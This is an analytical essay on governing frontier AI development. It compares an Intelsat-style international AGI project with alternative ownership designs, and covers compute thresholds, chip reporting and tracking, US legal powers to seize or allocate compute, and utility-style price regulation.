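The Soviet Union founded a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. Eutelsat, a European satellite organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983, and President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat the following year. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and soon took over much of the telephone traffic.

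American dominance inside Intelsat ended sooner. Europe had accepted it in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and took management away from Comsat by 1979. They also set up a procedure for members that wanted separate regional systems.

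Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support a network that served poor countries cheaply. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

### From satellites to AI

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to consider the same form for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at practically all economically valuable mental work. They argue that Intelsat would be a good model if governments built AGI together, not that governments should do so. The United States was a superpower with a large technical lead, yet it chose to share control through Intelsat. It got from the 1962 Act to a signed agreement in only two years because it negotiated with a few allies and left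 the hardest questions for later.

An AI agreement could take longer than the satellite agreement did. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system in the early 1960s, but they lacked the technology. Today the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, so America's partners could hold out for better terms. The American government had also developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the American rockets, whereas private companies own almost all AI chips. Comsat only had to pre-empt one company's plans, but an AI project would have to absorb or displace several companies that already have customers, data centres and enormous spending commitments. This looks like a bigger obstacle than the partners' bargaining power.

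MacAskill later drafted a detailed design, with a treaty in plain English, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, four countries that already share intelligence with it (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan, home to the world's most important chipmaker, would have no founder's vote, because he hopes that leaving it out will make China more willing to join later.

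The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and own the resulting models. Member countries would stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. The draft treaty is looser, since it allows runs above 10²⁷ operations outside the project if the project approves them and can verify that the model is not learning to automate AI research. A hundred thousand H100s would take about 290 days to complete a run of that size. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get cheap, restricted access to the models and a share of the profits. Any country that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

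The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the limit, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

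The two-thirds vote protects the smaller members less than it seems to. If companies bought all of the open 23% as non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It could then pass a major decision alone, unless the treaty counted non-voting shares in the total. The other founders would have to rely on the rule that six of the nine must agree, which the draft treaty omits.

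This design also drops Intelsat's link between ownership and use. A country that bought a lot of AI services but owned few shares would want low prices but have little power to get them.

### Who would hold the weights?

To discourage the United States from seizing the project, MacAskill would put half of its data centres in other founding countries and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. He would also encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders.

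Cryptographers have a standard method for this, called secret sharing. The project would choose a random curve

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where k is the key that unlocks the weights, and give each of the nine founders a different point on it. Any six points determine the whole curve, and therefore k. If the project does the sums in suitable finite arithmetic, five points reveal nothing about k.

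The scheme protects stored copies of a model, but the model has to be unlocked to run, and its weights then sit in chips on some country's territory. Special hardware can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor, but a government that holds the machines would have plenty of time to attack that protection. The kill switches are a second line of defence, provided the host country can't disconnect them.

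### Does sharing the project spread the technology?

A project with nine founding governments would give more people the chance to steal or leak its work. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes his case as the one that raises worries about including allies, though he also lists several American spies.

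MacAskill and Hadshar would respond by keeping the membership small, perhaps limited to the Five Eyes countries, or by giving only the founders full technical access. The encrypted weights in the 2026 design serve the same purpose, and members that had agreed not to train frontier models would have less use for what they learned. MacAskill and Hadshar also think that some technologies should be shared to keep power from becoming too concentrated. Abecassis and colleagues count wider diffusion as a benefit of multinational development, since members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology from everyone else.

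These answers work better for weights than for ideas. An engineer can remember a training method and take it to another job. An AI project trying to stay ahead would be reckless to promise free access to all technical data, as Intelsat did.

But today's laboratories leak too. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it. A government-backed project could probably do better. However, Belfield warns that the strictest security, with intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless offices, would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their work.

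### The safety argument for a single builder

MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because he thinks it would make AGI safer. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When several developers are close together, one that pauses for safety work risks losing its lead to a less careful rival.
2. A project with no rival within reach can pause without that risk.
3. It would use some of the extra time to test its models and correct dangerous behaviour, so a catastrophic accident would become less likely.
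4. Several countries would have to agree on the most important decisions, so no single country could use the finished system to dominate the others.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the project would have no close rival. A treaty binds only the countries that sign it, and MacAskill himself assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own network. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, likewise argues that no kind of joint project would remove its competitors without further measures. A binding agreement among all the capable countries could remove them, but it could also slow several licensed companies at once, so the safety gain would not depend on a single builder.

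Merging the Western laboratories would still help if China did not join, because the merged project could probably pause for longer. A developer can pause without being overtaken only if the pause is shorter than its lead over its nearest rival. An American laboratory's nearest rival is often another American laboratory, while the merged project's would probably be a Chinese developer working with much less compute.

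The larger training runs would extend the lead. On Epoch AI's estimates of falling costs and rising spending, a follower closes a fourfold gap in compute in about eight months. If the project used ten times as much compute as its closest rival, its lead would last

8 × log(10) / log(4) ≈ 13 months

With three times as much, it would last about six months. These figures are rough and assume that both sides use their chips equally well. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, which is plausible if it comes at the right moment. He accepts that the bigger runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks more control over the final stages is worth it.

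A project with a long lead might not use the extra time for safety work. Investors would want returns, generals would want new capabilities, and a president might want results before an election. The project would also have only one safety programme, so if its researchers misunderstood a danger, no rival laboratory at the frontier would be there to notice the mistake.

The claim about domination is also weak. The United States would have a majority of the votes and host half of the data centres and probably the contractors, so it would be better placed than anyone else to take over the project. A treaty would make a takeover more visible and give the United States more to lose by attempting one, so the international project would still be an improvement on a purely American one. MacAskill favours the international project only tentatively, and lists bureaucracy, less innovation and abuse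 of concentrated power among its risks.

### Three other designs

Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and private companies. Abecassis and colleagues would pool the resources of middle-sized economies, leaving out the United States and China. Bostrom would keep ordinary companies and spread their shares more widely.

| Design | Who owns it? | Who decides? | Are rival frontier developers allowed? | How soon could it start? |
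|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" | Member countries and outside investors, with 52% for the United States | Members, by weighted vote | Not in member countries, unless the project approves | Intelsat's first agreement took two years; this one would probably take longer |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Governments and companies jointly | The American government, after consulting the others | Yes at first; perhaps not later | Years or decades for the full version, sooner for a pilot |
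| Abecassis and colleagues' multinational partnership | Member countries other than the United States and China | Appointed managers under the members' oversight | Yes | No timetable, though some of the computers already exist |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Company directors, within the host government's rules | Yes, unless the government licenses only one | Almost at once, under existing company law |

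Belfield models his allied AI project on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led that programme, a private contractor built the aircraft, and allies received technology and subcontracts according to how much they paid. The AI project would put its clusters in the United States. Allies would have no formal votes, but they could threaten to withdraw their money, researchers and chip-making equipment. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and the misuse ranking depends on the US government listening to partners it could lawfully ignore.

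The best feature of Belfield's plan is that governments could test it before committing. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one model. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster. They would bring in the remaining private projects only later, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership. Belfield notes that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

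The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would add another frontier AI developer, so it doesn't support the argument that a single developer would have time to be careful. They want it to make its members independent of American and Chinese models. A country that relies on those models can lose access to them, and one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. The partnership would work from a few core sites and license its models to its members.

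A project without the United States would start far behind in compute. Data from October 2025 show 79,000 H100-equivalents in the other G7 countries and 1.08 million in the United States. The true American total must be much higher, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million by the end of that year. Five European gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have less than a third of OpenAI's total, if each chip matched one H100.

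Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, many of whom would not return.

### An ordinary company with many more owners

Bostrom thinks the world should start with the existing AI companies and let anyone, in any country, buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies as they saw fit but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could license only that company, waive antitrust law so that it could buy its competitors, and restrict everyone else's access to chips. That company would then be a privately owned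 version of the one authorised project.

He prefers this model to Intelsat first because courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new treaty organisation would be untested. The company would also be quicker to set up and would need little or no government money. Foreign governments and wealthy individuals who owned shares would have a reason to defend the company against seizure, and perhaps less reason to race against it. Parts of the model already exist, since anyone with access to the American stock market can buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta, and Anthropic was planning its own listing in late 2026.

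Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans owned a project equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The advantage is small, and the comparison leaves out Intelsat, which also shared ownership among countries.

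Control could be much less equal than ownership. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, that 1% would carry 85% of the votes. He would like votes to be widely spread too, but he also mentions giving founders the shares with the most votes.

He concedes that an Intelsat-style project has some advantages. Governments might consider it more legitimate than a foreign corporation and be more willing to close their own projects in its favour. They would also be less likely to lose part of their profits to American taxes.

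Foreign governments may also doubt any promise from Washington, especially one that a later president could break. Foreigners buy American shares and bonds in huge quantities, which suggests that they trust American property law more than American politics. But a government would be far more tempted to override property rights in a company that could shift the balance of military power than in an ordinary company. Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard in which several countries hold keys and American data centres run only while enough of those countries send signals. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four signals, they would shut down whenever any six or more countries stayed silent.

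Some people object to a plan that would secure the fortunes of AI laboratories' founders, because they think the laboratories have endangered everyone. Governments could tax very large gains more heavily, but a rate close to 100% would amount to the confiscation that Bostrom wants to rule out.

If researchers can't make AGI safe in time, somebody has to stop the company. Bostrom relies on the directors to withhold a dangerous model or the host government to forbid its release. But he also wants political and economic elites to own shares, so that they will protect the company from seizure. Politicians who owned those shares would lose money whenever they ordered the company to pause.

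## What powers would a chartered body need?

A chartered body needs legal powers to hold frontier AI to public terms, no matter who owns the body. It must know which developers its rules cover and where their chips are. It may have to acquire compute and allocate it. It must also be able to protect models from theft, halt a dangerous training run or release, and punish anyone who evades the rules. In December 2026, American law provided these powers only in part. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were moving ahead with their own rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive law.

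### Why regulators start with compute

Sastry and colleagues rate compute as highly detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in supply, which makes it governable. They rate data, algorithms and skilled people low or medium on each of these properties. In 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts, so a regulator would have few sites to inspect.

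Algorithms are much harder to control. American officials tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Finished models are also hard to track, because a single copy needs few chips to run. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that rules on using models can't prevent the worst harms by themselves, so governments also need rules on developing them. They would exempt small-scale computing, where inspection would invade people's privacy for little gain in safety.

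### Defining who is covered

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses the same threshold as California, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

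To see what 10²⁶ operations means in practice, take Nvidia's B200, a chip that data centres have installed in large numbers since 2025. Its peak speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose that a training run achieves 40% of the peak. With 10,000 chips, the run would last

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 129 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 100,000 chips it would last about 13 days. Either way, at a rent of $3 per chip per hour, it would cost about $93 million. Developers who train at 8-bit precision can roughly halve these times and costs.

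A fixed line loses its meaning as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−12t/h)

after t years. Estimates of h vary widely. Epoch AI's eight-month estimate, which covers language models, has a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had estimated sixteen months for image recognition.

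| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year for what takes 10²⁶ today | After three years | Time until 10²⁶ operations can match a 10²⁷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 53 months |

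If a language model uses just enough training compute to be covered by the law, the middle estimate is that a developer could reproduce it a year later with about a third of the compute and fall outside the law. Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest, because Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most at large scale. But developers can also stay under a training-compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by letting a finished model reason for longer.

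Lowering the line every year would keep up with capability, but would also cover more and more developers. If the line halved every eight months, in three years it would fall to a training run that costs about $4 million at today's prices, which many companies and some universities can afford. Those developers would by then have models as capable as the ones that first worried Congress, so exempting them isn't obviously right either.

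Revenue is an alternative test. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft House bill that would cover companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. This would exempt small firms, but also a rich laboratory that has no product to sell yet. It might be better to use compute to decide who must report and tests of the model itself to decide who needs a charter. Congress would have to create the charter requirement by statute, and should let the regulator change the compute threshold without a new Act.

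### Seeing who holds compute

A chartered body would need to make owners register their chips and report large training runs, unless it owned every large cluster itself and could read its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help with this oversight, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. It gives them four jobs: keep models and chips secure, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers claim, and cut off customers who break the rules.

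Cloud companies already have much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. A training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks and moves data constantly among them, while serving users produces many smaller jobs that rise and fall with demand. A cloud company can therefore probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size without reading the customer's code. But it can't tell what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues think further research might let customers prove these things without revealing their secrets.

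Cloud companies also can't see each other's customers. A developer could divide a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three of them, and each would see only 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. Dividing a run slows it down, but a regulator would still have to add up the companies' reports. Google, which supplies its own developers, would have to report on itself, so inspectors would need to check its records directly.

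The timing of reports matters as much as their coverage, because a 13-day training run could start and finish between two monthly reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before beginning a large training run, and cloud companies check for that notification before providing the chips.

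The United States briefly had a domestic reporting rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 44,000 Nvidia B200 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The strongest federal rule now covers the use of chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to the remote use of chips, to stop companies in restricted countries from renting chips in a third country when they can't import them (BIS, 2026). Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other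 countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their use changes.

The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so the threshold is about 333 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule is therefore much stricter for Chinese customers abroad than any American rule is for domestic developers.

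The legal basis for US restrictions on remote access to AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. That bill has not become law. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, another bill, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. A charter regulator would need a statute that made reporting compulsory and applied it to domestic customers.

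A trusted server could help to locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This may reveal that someone has smuggled a chip to another continent, but not who is using it or for what. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, which covers just over 100,000 chips, perhaps 1% of the world's AI compute.

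The Chip Security Act would require such measures for exported chips within a year and leave the Commerce Department to choose the method. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that audits, one of the options, need only be "periodic", which would give a smuggler time to put the chips back. The Act would not create a register of chips inside the United States.

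### Buying or taking compute

A public corporation could buy chips and data centres like any other customer. It would need money from Congress, and the Government Corporation Control Act bars federal agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation unless a law specifically authorizes it. A large public order would raise prices for other buyers if chips were already scarce.

If owners refused to sell, the government could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". The Supreme Court interprets public use broadly, so compute for a public corporation would probably qualify. The Court has also held that the amendment protects movable goods and trade secrets, so the government would have to pay for chips and, most likely, model weights.

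An agency can take property only if Congress has authorised it. The general federal condemnation statute covers real estate, so it might extend to a data centre's land and buildings but not to the chips inside. Congress gave the Tennessee Valley Authority its own power to take land for dams. A similar law for compute would have to name chips, rental contracts and model weights.

A charter might give the government access to weights without a compulsory purchase. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), pesticide makers had to give a regulator secret data to obtain a licence. The Supreme Court held that the government owed no compensation for data submitted after the law set out how the regulator could use them. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit that growers could be required to exchange for part of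 their crop. An AI company already in business when Congress imposed charters would compare itself to the raisin growers. The government would reply that selling frontier AI is more like selling dangerous chemicals. The government would have the stronger argument if it asked only to inspect the weights, but the company would if the government wanted to keep them.

A president can't seize private facilities by order without authority from the Constitution or a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave it to him. Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and chosen not to.

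Courts still judge presidential power using a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. No statute clearly authorises a president to seize data centres or AI laboratories. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of private ones, which is different from taking over a business. A president who seized a laboratory by order alone would therefore have a weak case, though judges might hesitate to intervene during a real emergency.

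### What is a frontier laboratory worth?

Courts usually set compensation at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. They can find this price for a chip or a warehouse from recent sales, but a frontier laboratory is much harder to value.

OpenAI's valuation rose 47%, from $852 billion in March 2026 to about $1.25 trillion in November. These prices come from investors who bought small stakes, often with special rights, so they don't show what the whole company would sell for. The alternative is to estimate future profits. If next year's profit is P, investors want a return of r, and profits grow at a steady rate g, the company is worth P / (r − g). Suppose P is $50 billion and r is 10%. The company is worth $714 billion if profits grow 3% a year, and $1.67 trillion if they grow 7%. Nobody can say which growth rate is right, and many AI companies have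 no profit.

If the government took over a company, it couldn't pay only for the equipment. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owners were entitled to compensation for the customers they lost as well as for the use of the plant. Congress can't set the price by statute, because the Court decided in 1893 that judges have the final say on what compensation is just. If the charter law had already reduced the company's value, the two sides would also dispute whether to use its value from before or after the law.

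The public could also lose much of what it paid for. Researchers may resign the day after a takeover, but the government would still owe compensation based on the company's value while they worked there. For these reasons, taking data centres looks more practical than taking laboratories.

### Sharing out scarce compute

Once a body controls compute, it has to decide who gets it. Sastry and colleagues list several aims that allocation could serve, such as favouring defensive and beneficial uses of AI, spreading access more widely, or changing the overall pace of progress.

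Suppose a chartered body has 100,000 chips, and each costs $2 an hour to run. A frontier developer wants 80,000 and would pay up to $6 an hour for each. A drug company wants 30,000 and would pay up to $4. Universities want 40,000 and can pay only $2.

| Method | Developer gets | Drug company gets | Universities get | Hourly price per chip | Body's hourly surplus over cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
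| Auction | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | $4 | $200,000 |
| Queue, with the universities first and the developer last | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | $2 | $0 |
| Quota of 50% for developers, 20% for other companies and 30% for research | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | $2 | $0 |

In the auction, all the winners pay the highest losing bid, which is $4 because the drug company would have taken another 10,000 chips at that price. The chips go to the highest bidders, and the public earns a surplus. But a university studying a rare disease may be unable to pay for work that is worth a great deal to other people. An auction would also give most of the compute to the largest developers, which is a poor result if the charter is supposed to limit their power.

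Allocating compute by queue is simple and doesn't favour particular applicants, but it rewards people who ask early and encourages everyone to ask for too much. Those at the front can also resell their allocation at a profit. Lottery winners can do the same. American regulators used lotteries in the 1980s to give away licences for mobile telephone networks, and one group that won the Cape Cod licence in 1989 sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. A body that sold chips at half the market price would have to ban resale and enforce the ban.

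A charter could protect research or safety work directly by setting quotas that reserve computing time for it. Governments already do something similar with scientific supercomputers. The US Energy Department awards about 60% of the time on its largest machines through a competition in which panels of scientists review proposals. Quotas work less well when officials can't tell one purpose from another, because a developer could describe commercial training as safety research. Industries would also lobby for bigger shares.

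Combining allocation methods changes which applicants lose out, but some still do. If the body reserved 30,000 chips for universities and auctioned the rest, the developer would buy all 70,000 and the drug company would get none. Medium-sized companies have reason to worry about such a compromise, because they attract less public sympathy than universities and have less money than the laboratories.

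Federal law gives no official a general power to tell private cloud companies which customers to serve first. Congress has considered a narrower rule for exports, the Gain AI Act, which would have required manufacturers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland. A chartered body could allocate its own chips under its founding statute, but it would need further authority to allocate anyone else's.

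### Securing models and chips

Model theft would defeat most of the other powers, since a stolen model can run where no charter applies. Laboratories have reason to spend too little on preventing it, because much of the harm would fall on the public, and a company that slows its work to keep out a foreign intelligence service may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist proposes that the government select areas for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, more than twice the power that all of OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025. The government would speed up permits there and lend money for power stations. In return, AI companies would have to protect their systems against the most capable state hackers. Federal agencies would help by screening staff, guarding chip shipments and attacking the defences to test them. The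 government could begin under its existing powers over permits and loans, but the security requirements would bind only companies that wanted its help, and those that could find power elsewhere could decline.

A charter could impose the same security standard on everyone. Meanwhile, the November rule loosened federal law by removing an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The previous administration issued that control in January 2025, and its successor never enforced it.

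### Stopping a run or a release

A regulator can stop a training run by having the data centre cut off the customer's access or the power. It can delay or later withdraw a model that customers use over the internet. It can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it needs the power to act before they are released. An American court might see an advance ban on publishing weights as a limit on free speech, since appeals courts have treated encryption source code as protected expression, though that argument is harder to make for weights because people can't read them.

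No federal official had a general power to stop a frontier training run or release at the end of 2026. An executive order in June asked developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September provides for internal and external auditors but is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By contrast, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. American regulators would need a statute such as the one Representative Jayapal has proposed, which provides for shutdown orders and approval before release.

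Engineers might eventually build some of this control into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, and chips that need permission from several parties before they start a large run. Experts disagree sharply about whether such mechanisms could withstand a hostile government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A charter written in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors and cloud companies.

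### Punishing evasion

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of getting caught. If hiding a training run saves a developer $50 million and regulators catch one such run in four, the fine has to exceed $200 million. California's frontier law caps fines at $1 million per violation, about 1% of the rental cost of a training run at the law's threshold. The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

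Export law is tougher on individuals, who can go to prison for up to twenty years for deliberate violations. WilmerHale explains that the November export rule applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including a data-centre operator who had no part in importing them. A charter law could do the same, so that a developer couldn't escape it by moving its chips to a shell company.

IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a bill that would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring export cases, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute. A related bill would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service. After five years, on the middle estimate of efficiency gains, a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations to train would take less than 1% of that, and a developer could rebuild it for under $1 million.

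## How would price caps and rate-of-return limits work for compute?

A duty to serve customers on reasonable terms has little effect until someone decides what price is reasonable. Regulators have two standard methods for private firms. Rate-of-return regulation sets prices so that revenue covers the firm's actual costs plus an allowed profit on its capital. A price cap lets prices change only by a formula fixed in advance, regardless of how the firm's costs change. Regulators developed both methods in industries whose equipment lasts for decades, while AI chips may be obsolete in five years.

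### The two formulas

Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission first works out how much revenue the firm needs in a year:

R = O + D + T + r × B

Here O is operating cost (such as electricity and staff), D is depreciation, T is taxes, r is the allowed return and B is the rate base. Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its expected life, and the rate base is the capital the firm has invested but not yet recovered through depreciation. The commission then divides R by expected sales to get a price. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes this process as "one big division problem".

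Most of the argument at a hearing is about r, the allowed rate of return. The Supreme Court requires a return in line with what investors earn on other businesses of similar risk, as Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) explains. American electric utilities typically get about 9.7% on their shareholders' money, while Treasury bonds yield around 5%. *Governing the Grid* argues that the utilities' return is too generous for companies with captive customers and almost no risk of default.

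A price cap needs no yearly calculation of costs:

P(next year) ≤ P(this year) × (1 + I − X)

In an I − X price cap, I is inflation and X is the productivity gain that the regulator expects. If inflation is 3% and X is 5%, the price must fall by 2%, even if the firm's costs rise.

Under rate-of-return regulation, customers pay for cost overruns unless the regulator finds that the firm spent imprudently, which is hard to prove afterward. Under a price cap, investors pay for overruns and keep any savings until the regulator next reviews the cap. Reviews usually happen every few years and take the firm's recent costs into account, so a firm that expects one soon has less reason to cut costs.

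### What happened to telephone prices

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated AT&T's interstate prices by rate of return until 1989. By then AT&T had lost its local telephone companies in the 1984 break-up and was competing with MCI and others for long-distance customers. A company that sells both regulated and competitive services can charge the costs of the competitive ones to its regulated customers, and regulators struggle to detect this because the services share many costs. Under a price cap, the company gains nothing by shifting costs this way, since higher reported costs don't raise the permitted price.

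Britain capped British Telecom's prices in 1984, and the FCC capped AT&T's in July 1989. The FCC set X, the percentage subtracted from inflation to get the allowed annual price change, at 3%: 2.5% for the industry's past productivity gains and 0.5% for customers.

The FCC began combining the two methods for the largest local telephone companies in 1991. A company that accepted an X of 3.3% kept all its profit up to a return of 12.25%, shared the next four percentage points equally with customers, and gave them everything above that. A company with $10 billion of capital and a return of 14.25% would have given customers $100 million. By 1997 the FCC had raised X to 6.5% and dropped the sharing rule. A federal appeals court decided in 1999 that the FCC had not properly justified the new figure.

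Long-distance prices fell after 1989, but they had already been falling, partly because the FCC was cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks. This makes the price cap's effect hard to measure. The argument over X is more instructive for AI, because telephone regulators had decades of productivity data and still needed to double their estimate of X within a few years.

### A $40 billion data centre

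A hypothetical data centre has 500,000 accelerators (AI chips) and cost $40 billion to build and equip. It costs $2 billion a year to operate, and customers use 80% of its capacity, or about 3.5 billion chip-hours a year. The regulator allows a 10% return and writes off the whole investment in equal amounts over five years. The table leaves out tax.

| Year | Rate base at start | Depreciation | Allowed return | Operating cost | Revenue | Price per chip-hour |
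|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 billion | $8 billion | $4.0 billion | $2 billion | $14.0 billion | $4.00 |
| 2 | $32 billion | $8 billion | $3.2 billion | $2 billion | $13.2 billion | $3.77 |
| 3 | $24 billion | $8 billion | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | $12.4 billion | $3.54 |
| 4 | $16 billion | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion | $11.6 billion | $3.31 |
| 5 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $10.8 billion | $3.08 |

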